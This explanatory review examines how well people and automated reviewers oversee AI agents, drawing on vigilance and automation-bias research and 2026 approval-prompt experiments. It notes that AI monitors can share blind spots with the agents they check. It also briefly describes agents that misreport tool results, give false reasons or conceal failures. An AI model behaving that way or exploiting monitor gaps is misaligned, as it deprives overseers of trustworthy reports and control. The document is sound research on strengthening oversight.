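# How well people oversee autonomous AI agents, and how organisations measure their monitoring

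## What human oversight of an AI agent is, and when it is effective

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's own software. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent carries out instructions such as "pay this month's supplier invoices", which can involve transferring money, moving files and sending messages. Agents make mistakes, so companies and regulators generally call for human oversight, in which a person notices and corrects an agent's faults before, during or after it acts. Monitoring is a wider term for everything an organisation does to observe its agents, whether people or software do the observing.

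Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that assigning a person to oversee an agent does not make the oversight reliable. They add that the person responsible for an agent's safety is often its user, who has a job to finish.

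### An office task, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk gives an agent the instruction about invoices. A large language model interprets the request and breaks it into a plan: find the invoices in the mailbox, match each to a purchase order, enter the payment, and email the supplier. Other software then carries out the plan through the mail program, the accounting system and the bank's interface. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between the request and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

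Faults can enter at either transition. The agent might take "this month's" to refer to the invoice date when the clerk meant the due date. Or the plan might be right, but the accounting system times out and the agent pays the same supplier twice. If the totals still look plausible, the fault is a silent defect, meaning that it triggers no error message and passes the available checks.

In a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw an agent reach an acceptable answer by a faulty method. Researchers had asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly as a proxy for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the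 fault only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

### Before, during and after

The clerk can oversee the invoice run by approving each payment before it goes out, watching the agent while it works, or reviewing the payments afterwards. Lawyers and engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop". Langer, Dachselt and colleagues also use these terms in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar.

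Approval usually takes the form of an approval prompt, in which the agent asks a person for permission before it takes an action. The person can then stop a mistake before it happens, but the prompt may show too little to reveal one. If it shows only a supplier's name and an amount, for example, the person can't tell that the same invoice has already been paid. People can also approve a whole plan at once, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong account number in one payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

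Watching the run lets the clerk stop it halfway, if the clerk can keep up. Passi and Singh describe a run by Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer that question. A log of that length is tedious to read at leisure, and harder to follow while it is growing and the plan is changing.

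When the clerk reviews payments afterwards, he or she has the most evidence but the least power to act, because the money has gone. How much this matters depends on the time to detection, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the moment someone responsible notices it. The bank may be able to recall a payment from this morning, but is less likely to be able to recall one from last quarter. Reviewing many runs can also reveal drift, which is gradual change in an agent's behaviour, its inputs or its reviewers' standards. No single event marks drift, so a reviewer can't see it in one payment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks at the system's behaviour over many tasks and may redesign or retrain it.

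Some oversight happens before the agent starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they also configured their agents in advance and drew up plans with them. For the clerk, the equivalent would be a spending limit, or a rule that the agent may pay only suppliers already on file. Such limits prevent faults, leaving fewer for a reviewer to catch, so the reviewer's record of catching faults doesn't measure how good the limits are.

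### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can achieve that. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. For example, a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles lacks self-control if the job is so dull that any normal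 person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger conflicting interest.

On their account, moral responsibility also requires the first three conditions, so they can describe effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an organisation cannot fairly blame an overseer for a failure it gave them no means of seeing or stopping. Passi and Singh worry about such unfair blame, and borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

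Passi and Singh divide oversight into four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge means adequately understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing what it is doing in a particular case, including the intermediate steps. Together they make up what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but separating them is useful for agents because the clerk may know that the agent confuses suppliers with similar names and still not see which account it has just picked. Control and intervention divide causal power in a similar way. Control means directing how the agent works, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or reversing it in time. Passi and Singh make intervention depend on the other three components, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot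 tell that the agent needs pausing. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and builders of the systems they observed tended to provide the means of intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation.

Passi and Singh's newer list has no counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions. They address the overseer's circumstances in their advice that organisations provide time, training and authority. This leaves a gap in explaining how often people catch faults, because a clerk who has approved two hundred payments that morning might have all four of their components and still approve the next one without checking it properly. The clerk might also want to go home, and Sterz and colleagues list the conflict between using a system and overseeing it among the things that undermine fitting intentions. Passi and Singh also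 include timeliness in their definition, while Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of many circumstances that weaken an overseer.

Neither list gives a numerical measure of effectiveness. Sterz and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. Evidence from different places is easier to compare if we define effective oversight by its result, as oversight that finds real faults and leads to their correction in time. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its results, specifically how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The conditions in the lists then help explain poor results.

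Nominal oversight exists on paper or on screen but rarely finds or changes anything, because at least one condition for effective oversight is missing. The clerk may have a "reject" button that the payment system ignores, a prompt that hides the account number, three hundred prompts to review before lunch, or a bonus that depends on the number of invoices cleared. Each of these looks like supervision from outside, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of this kind can create an illusion of control.

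### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, prevalence and coverage

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the faulty actions or outputs shown to them that they identify. Their false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they reject. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are faulty. Coverage is the share of an organisation's agents or agent actions that are monitored at all.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test in which people see 25 faces, then see the same 25 again and say whether each appeared before. Someone with no memory of the faces could score 100% by answering "yes" every time, so the test measures memory only if the second set also includes new faces. Tests of reviewers have the same flaw if they score only the errors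 found. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says such a test "rewards suspicion".

Signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on perception, separates the two things that a raw score mixes up. One is sensitivity, how well a person can tell faulty from sound. The other is response bias, how readily the person raises an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a way to study how people detect errors in AI output. The usual measure of sensitivity is

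d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. The encyclopedia entry compares two people. One has a catch rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%; the other has 98% and 50%. The second looks far better on catches and worse on overall accuracy (74% against 84%). Yet d′ is about 2 for both. They can tell the two kinds of item apart equally well, and the second simply objects more often.

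The practical effect of those rates depends on prevalence, the share of payments that are faulty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are faulty, a prevalence of 1%. The first person would catch about 8 of them and wrongly reject about 158 other payments. The second would catch nearly all 10 but wrongly reject 495, too many for any accounts department to tolerate for long. A third person who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when faults are rare.

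### A worked example, with invented figures

The following numbers are invented. An agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Monitoring sends 40% of the actions to a person. That person catches 15% of the harmful ones that arrive, and acts in time on 80% of those caught. Assume for now that the selection has nothing to do with risk, so that 4 of the 10 harmful actions are among the 400 reviewed. The number stopped each day is then

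10 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.48.

Of the 10 harmful actions each day, six never reach a person, 3.4 reach someone who lets them through, and 0.12 are discovered too late. People therefore stop about one harmful action every two days in time, but the organisation can truthfully tell its customers that people review hundreds of agent actions every day.

| Change to the arrangement | Coverage | Catch rate | Timely action | Harmful actions stopped per day, out of 10 |
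|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Always act in time | 40% | 15% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Send every action to a person | 100% | 15% | 80% | 1.20 |
| Catch every harmful action that arrives | 40% | 100% | 80% | 3.20 |
| Send every action, but tired reviewers catch less | 100% | 6% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Raise all three to 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 7.29 |

Because the factors multiply, the lowest one, here the catch rate, offers the most room for improvement. Perfecting it would multiply the result by almost seven, compared with two and a half for coverage and one and a quarter for timely action. Even with a perfect catch rate, more than six harmful actions a day would still go unstopped, because most harmful actions never reach the reviewer.

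The table's fifth row drops the assumption that the factors are independent. Sending everything to a person multiplies the workload by two and a half, and if that lowers the catch rate from 15% to 6%, the extra reviewing does not increase the total caught. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource for this reason, and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one on their three-hundredth routine approval.

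The assumption that actions are selected for review at random can also be wrong, and this may help the organisation. The multiplication depends on the share of *harmful* actions that reach a person, and a good filter might send only 5% of all actions but include most of the harmful ones. Many organisations therefore use an automated reviewer, a model that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions in place of a person. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of agent activity at the leading AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review, and AI monitors do most of the reviewing of AI research and development work. That is far below the 40% invented for the example. If actions were selected at random, a rate of 0.01% would send a person one of the example agent's actions every ten days. Oversight at that rate depends heavily on the filter, and an AI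 monitor may share blind spots with the agents it oversees.

The 15% catch rate also has to be read alongside the share of sound actions the reviewer rejects. If that share is also 15%, d′ is zero, and the organisation could catch as many unsound actions by rejecting 15% of all actions at random. If the reviewer rejects only 1% of sound actions, d′ is about 1.3, which means the reviewer has some ability to tell unsound actions from sound ones but still misses 85% of the unsound ones.

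### How well oversight works, and how well organisations know it

The organisation in the example could not do this calculation itself. Its logs would show 1,000 actions, 400 reviews and, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, four or five rejections a day. They would not show that ten actions were harmful, because nobody recorded the ones that everybody missed. The same logs would also fit an agent that took fewer than two harmful actions a day and a reviewer who caught nine in ten of those that reached review. We therefore need evidence both on how well oversight works and on how well organisations know this. An organisation can be badly wrong about how well its oversight works even if every figure it publishes is correct.

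To measure what share of faults reviewers catch, an organisation needs to know how many faults there were. It can insert known faults into normal work and check whether reviewers find them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for approval queues, along with recording how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they override the agent. Asking reviewers how well they think they did takes less effort but may mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight, the confidence of 36 participants stayed about the same from task to task, while their detection of defects varied a great deal.

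The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources because people oversee AI systems in many different settings.

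## Why people stop noticing faults in reliable automation

Psychologists were testing how well people monitor systems and images long before AI agents existed. Participants watched simulated radar, flew simulators and looked for tumours on X-rays. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg reviewed this research and argued that many "new" problems in overseeing AI are old ones. The experiments help explain why a trained and willing person with a working stop button can still miss much of what goes wrong.

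### Attention fades during a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank white surface, and reported each time it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements, according to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*.

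People who watched for two hours missed far more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low. Those who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Mackworth told one group to expect more skips while a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, but the warning had no effect. Another group received a telephone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and improved sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption, like the rest break. They report that interruptions and feedback on performance helped, but that urging people to be especially attentive did not, which is what a company does when it responds to a missed fault by reminding staff to review carefully.

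Researchers still disagree about what declines. In the early 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's sensitivity to signals (d′) held steady, but they became more reluctant to report doubtful ones. J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ itself fell. The signals in Mackworth and Taylor's study came faster, which might explain the difference, but Broadbent and Gregory then showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and again found no fall in d′. Jerison and Pickett raised a simpler possibility, that watchers stop looking part of the time.

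Lapses of this kind are hard to tell apart from the other two causes. Suppose that the person from the earlier example, with rates of 84% and 16%, ignores half of the items and lets them through. The rates halve to 42% and 8%, d′ falls from about 2 to about 1.2, and the criterion looks stricter, even though the person judges the other half exactly as before. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent studies that try to separate the three causes. One found evidence of all three, but later studies using the same method found robust evidence only for reluctance and lapses. Organisations can plausibly reduce both with breaks and feedback.

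### Consistent automation draws attention elsewhere

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had automated help. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

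After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so carelessness caused by good automation doesn't fully explain the result. Automation that behaves the same way from one minute to the next seems to give people less reason to keep looking at it.

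When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. The weakness therefore arose when they had other work to do, like an accounts clerk who answers email while an agent pays invoices. A colleague who only reviews payments may do better for a while, although Mackworth's results suggest that they will need breaks.

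### People miss more faults when faults are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for dangerous items in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays in view until the searcher moves on, whereas targets in vigilance experiments soon vanish, so fleeting signals can't explain the rise in misses.

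People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Trained professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, so its share of cases rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that they were in a study. The practice had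 missed 30% of the cancers during normal work. In the session, where half of the cases were cancers, the six missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

False alarms instead fell, from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be chance. With both pairs of rates, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, where the criterion was also stricter. Most of the extra misses seem to come from reluctance to call an abnormality. Some may reflect a real loss of discrimination, though pooling 14 people's readings can lower d′ by itself. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unavoidably flawed because one setting was a clinic and the other a laboratory. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder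 when they believe the patient is real.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review failed remedies for the low-prevalence effect in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Showing searchers which parts of an image they had not looked at didn't help, and neither did making them wait before answering. Adding a second searcher gave mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it meant flagging something in every image. When other researchers then asked people whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

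Inserting known targets and giving feedback improved detection. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students a search task with 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 feedback trials raised the students' catch rate on the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the inserted trials. By analogy, planting duplicate invoices might help a clerk notice duplicates but do little to help them notice altered bank details.

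### Automated advice outweighs other evidence

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what people do when a computer's advice conflicts with their instruments. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

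Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. The percentages are from Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. They knew it made mistakes and where to find the correct reading, but they often didn't look or didn't act on what they saw. They would have learned nothing new from the usual notice under a chatbot's text box that the system can make mistakes.

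Even so, the aid improved their work overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because it helped them with the 88 events it handled correctly. A manager who saw only the totals would keep the aid, perhaps rightly, but would not learn that its users responded incorrectly to more than half of the 12 events where it failed.

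Professional pilots did something similar on simulated flights. The cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that instructions meant to make pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this correlation emerged after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present, so an organisation that asks its reviewers afterwards what they checked may get honest but wrong answers.

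### Professionals who oversaw biased advice

The students in Skitka's experiment could have caught each error by checking a gauge. Human oversight laws also require people to catch faults that can't be seen in any single decision, such as discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

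Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

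The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Choices made with the generic AI disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but its users' own preferences still affected their choices, and bias by nationality remained. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

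This experiment doesn't yield a catch rate, because no individual recommendation counts as a fault. Its incentives also complicate the result, because the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports accuracy of about 91% for the generic models and about 85% for the fair ones. Following the discriminatory advice may therefore have served the goal the professionals were paid to pursue.

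### Automation removes the practice its supervisor needs

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, apart from the one in the mammography clinic. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops over years. When a machine takes over a task, operators stop practising it and lose touch with the details of the work. A better machine fails less often, which gives them fewer chances to prepare for a failure. But the organisation still expects them to step in when the machine does fail, which tends to happen in unusual cases that demand the most skill.

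A clerk who has matched invoices by hand for ten years knows which suppliers send the same bill twice, but may forget after three years of approving an agent's matches. A new colleague who has only approved the agent's matches will never have learned this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same point about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

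Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents have already started this process, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill, and initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. These findings give reason for concern, but a brain measurement during essay writing doesn't show that the writer will later miss an agent's mistake. Showing that would require testing the same reviewers on known faults before and after a long period of using agents. Even the World Economic Forum article, which treats the paradox as real, notes that the AI company Anthropic has declined to predict wholesale deskilling from its data on AI use.

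Mitchell and colleagues also worry that tired reviewers could teach agents to write summaries that make faults even harder to see. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If weary users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They have not measured whether this happens.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and that reading it takes attention that reviewers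 are already running out of. Their proposals include having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, rotating staff, and scheduling work without AI. The case for these doesn't depend on proof of lasting skill loss, since a break or an independent first judgement could help a reviewer the same day.

### When checking stops paying

People may also stop checking because it isn't worth their while. A check pays only if

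fault probability × loss from a fault × catch rate > cost of the check.

Suppose an undetected payment error costs €500, and a check takes €2 of the clerk's time and finds half of the errors. If 5% of payments are faulty, each check saves €12.50 on average (0.05 × 500 × 0.5). If the agent improves until only 0.1% are faulty, a check saves €0.25, an eighth of what it costs. Checking breaks even at a fault rate of 0.8%.

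The calculation is different for the clerk, who puts in all the effort but bears only part of the loss, perhaps through blame or extra work. The last column below assumes that the clerk bears a tenth of the loss and the full €2 cost.

| Share of payments that are faulty | Average saving per check, for the organisation | Average saving per check, for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €12.50 | €1.25 |
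| 1% | €2.50 | €0.25 |
| 0.1% | €0.25 | €0.025 |

At fault rates of 5% and 1%, each check benefits the organisation but not the clerk. At 0.1%, checking every payment manually is not worthwhile for either of them, but with 100,000 payments a year the organisation can still expect 100 errors, costing €50,000 in total. If the clerk has quietly stopped checking, managers may believe that review is halving that loss when it is not reducing it at all, and so see no reason to look for a cheaper safeguard.

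Experience can also mislead the clerk. At a true fault rate of 1%, each check is worth €2.50 to the organisation, slightly more than it costs. But a clerk who finds only half of the errors will see a rate of 0.5%, value each check at €1.25, and conclude that even the organisation would be better off without it. Once the clerk stops checking, they find no more errors, so the apparent rate drops to zero.

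Rare, expensive errors widen the gap further. Suppose one error in a hundred costs €500,000 instead of €500. The average loss per error rises to about €5,500, so a check is worth making even at a fault rate of 0.1%. Yet if a clerk has seen 20 errors, there is an 82% chance that none of them was an expensive one.

This explanation fits some of the laboratory results. Evans and colleagues think that caution about reporting rare events is usually sensible, and becomes harmful only in tasks such as cancer screening, where a miss has such serious consequences. Incentives seem to be only part of the explanation, though. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. Skitka's experiment is harder to interpret. Glancing at the gauges took the students very little effort, but a mistake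 also had little consequence for them, since they were taking part for course credit.

### What carries over to AI agents

The pace of the work determines which experiments apply. Watching an agent's live run is like watching Mackworth's clock, because a fault can pass while the person is looking elsewhere. Watching an agent is probably harder, since the clock's pointer moved only once a second and agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note. An approval prompt, like a mammogram, stays available until someone reviews it, so the research on rare targets is a better guide there, although catch rates can also fall over a session of prompts. Reviewing alarms from monitoring software closely resembles the work of network security analysts, who, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention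 system performance* describes, sift through large numbers of mostly false alerts.

Mistakes are far more common in the work of many agents than cancer is in screening mammograms (0.3%), so the agents' reviewers should be less prone to the prevalence effect. But an agent can go wrong in many ways, and the baggage game suggests that people will still miss a particular kind of error if it rarely appears.

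A larger difference is that participants in the laboratory had the evidence of a fault in front of them. The pointer visibly skipped, the gauges were always right, and radiologists found most of the cancers once they expected them. An agent's user often has only the agent's own account, and Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misreport what a tool returned, give reasons that did not drive their actions, or conceal failures. A clerk who reads such an account with complete attention will still approve the payment. The laboratory figures may therefore underestimate how many faults users of agents miss, and rest or motivation would not prevent these additional misses.

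Unlike most participants in these experiments, reviewers of agents can do more than look. A clerk can open the bank's own records, and a programmer can run the code. Software can do some of this at very low cost. If an automatic search for duplicates costs €0.10 per payment and finds half of the €500 errors, it pays for itself at any fault rate above 0.04%, far below the rate at which the clerk should give up. But these checks are also reliable automation, so people can grow complacent about them too. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who assume that an agent's code is correct because it passes its tests.

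## Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions

In 2026, several research teams mixed faulty agent actions with sound ones and recorded which ones people allowed at an approval prompt, to measure how often people stop a fault. The share of faults that participants caught ranged from 14% in one experiment to 76% in another. Automated reviewers caught between 7% and 89%.

### One dangerous command in each session

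Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer, rather than the user, allows or blocks actions. The company presented the experiment as part of its case for the change.

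A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run.

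The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. If a tester had checked everything that auto mode let through, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

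People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers had little reason to read carefully, because the code wasn't theirs and a destroyed database wouldn't have harmed them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or that one tester in seven reads prompts properly and the rest never do. An employer would want to know which, because in the second case it could assign approvals to the people who read carefully.

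Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8. Auto mode, with its 89% catch rate, would have to block two-thirds of safe commands to have a d′ that low. The true figure is probably far lower, since Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday sessions. The missing rates are therefore unlikely to reverse the result for commands like these.

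The planted commands may not be typical, however. If they came from categories that auto mode has explicit rules against, 89% overstates how well it would do on other faults. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any fault that everyone overlooked.

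Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. It used a model to grade them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was 6.3% in flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. Rates among flagged sessions also don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

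The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But Willison noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of a separate claim about attacks hidden in what an agent reads. Anthropic had earlier written that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The testers evidently did not review the commands carefully, so the experiment does not show how auto mode compares with a person who does.

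### Automated reviewers when the limits are unstated

Independent researchers have tested automated reviewers on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that auto mode approved most of the out-of-scope actions, and that many actions that changed something never reached the reviewer.

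Yang and colleagues then ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this. When an agent tried to delete a colleague's files, the reviewer approved the deletion.

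The researchers later added a sentence to the request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the recorded actions. The table shows both sets of results.

| Automated reviewer | Catch rate, original request | False-alarm rate, original request | Catch rate, limits stated | False-alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% | 92% | 2% |
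| Codex | 7% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% | 80% | 2% |

With the original requests, d′ is close to zero for all three products (slightly negative for Codex and Qwen Code), meaning that they blocked sound actions about as often as unsound ones. The samples are small, and the answers varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer was given the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, then 10, then 16. When the request stated the limits, d′ rose to between about 2.5 and 3.5.

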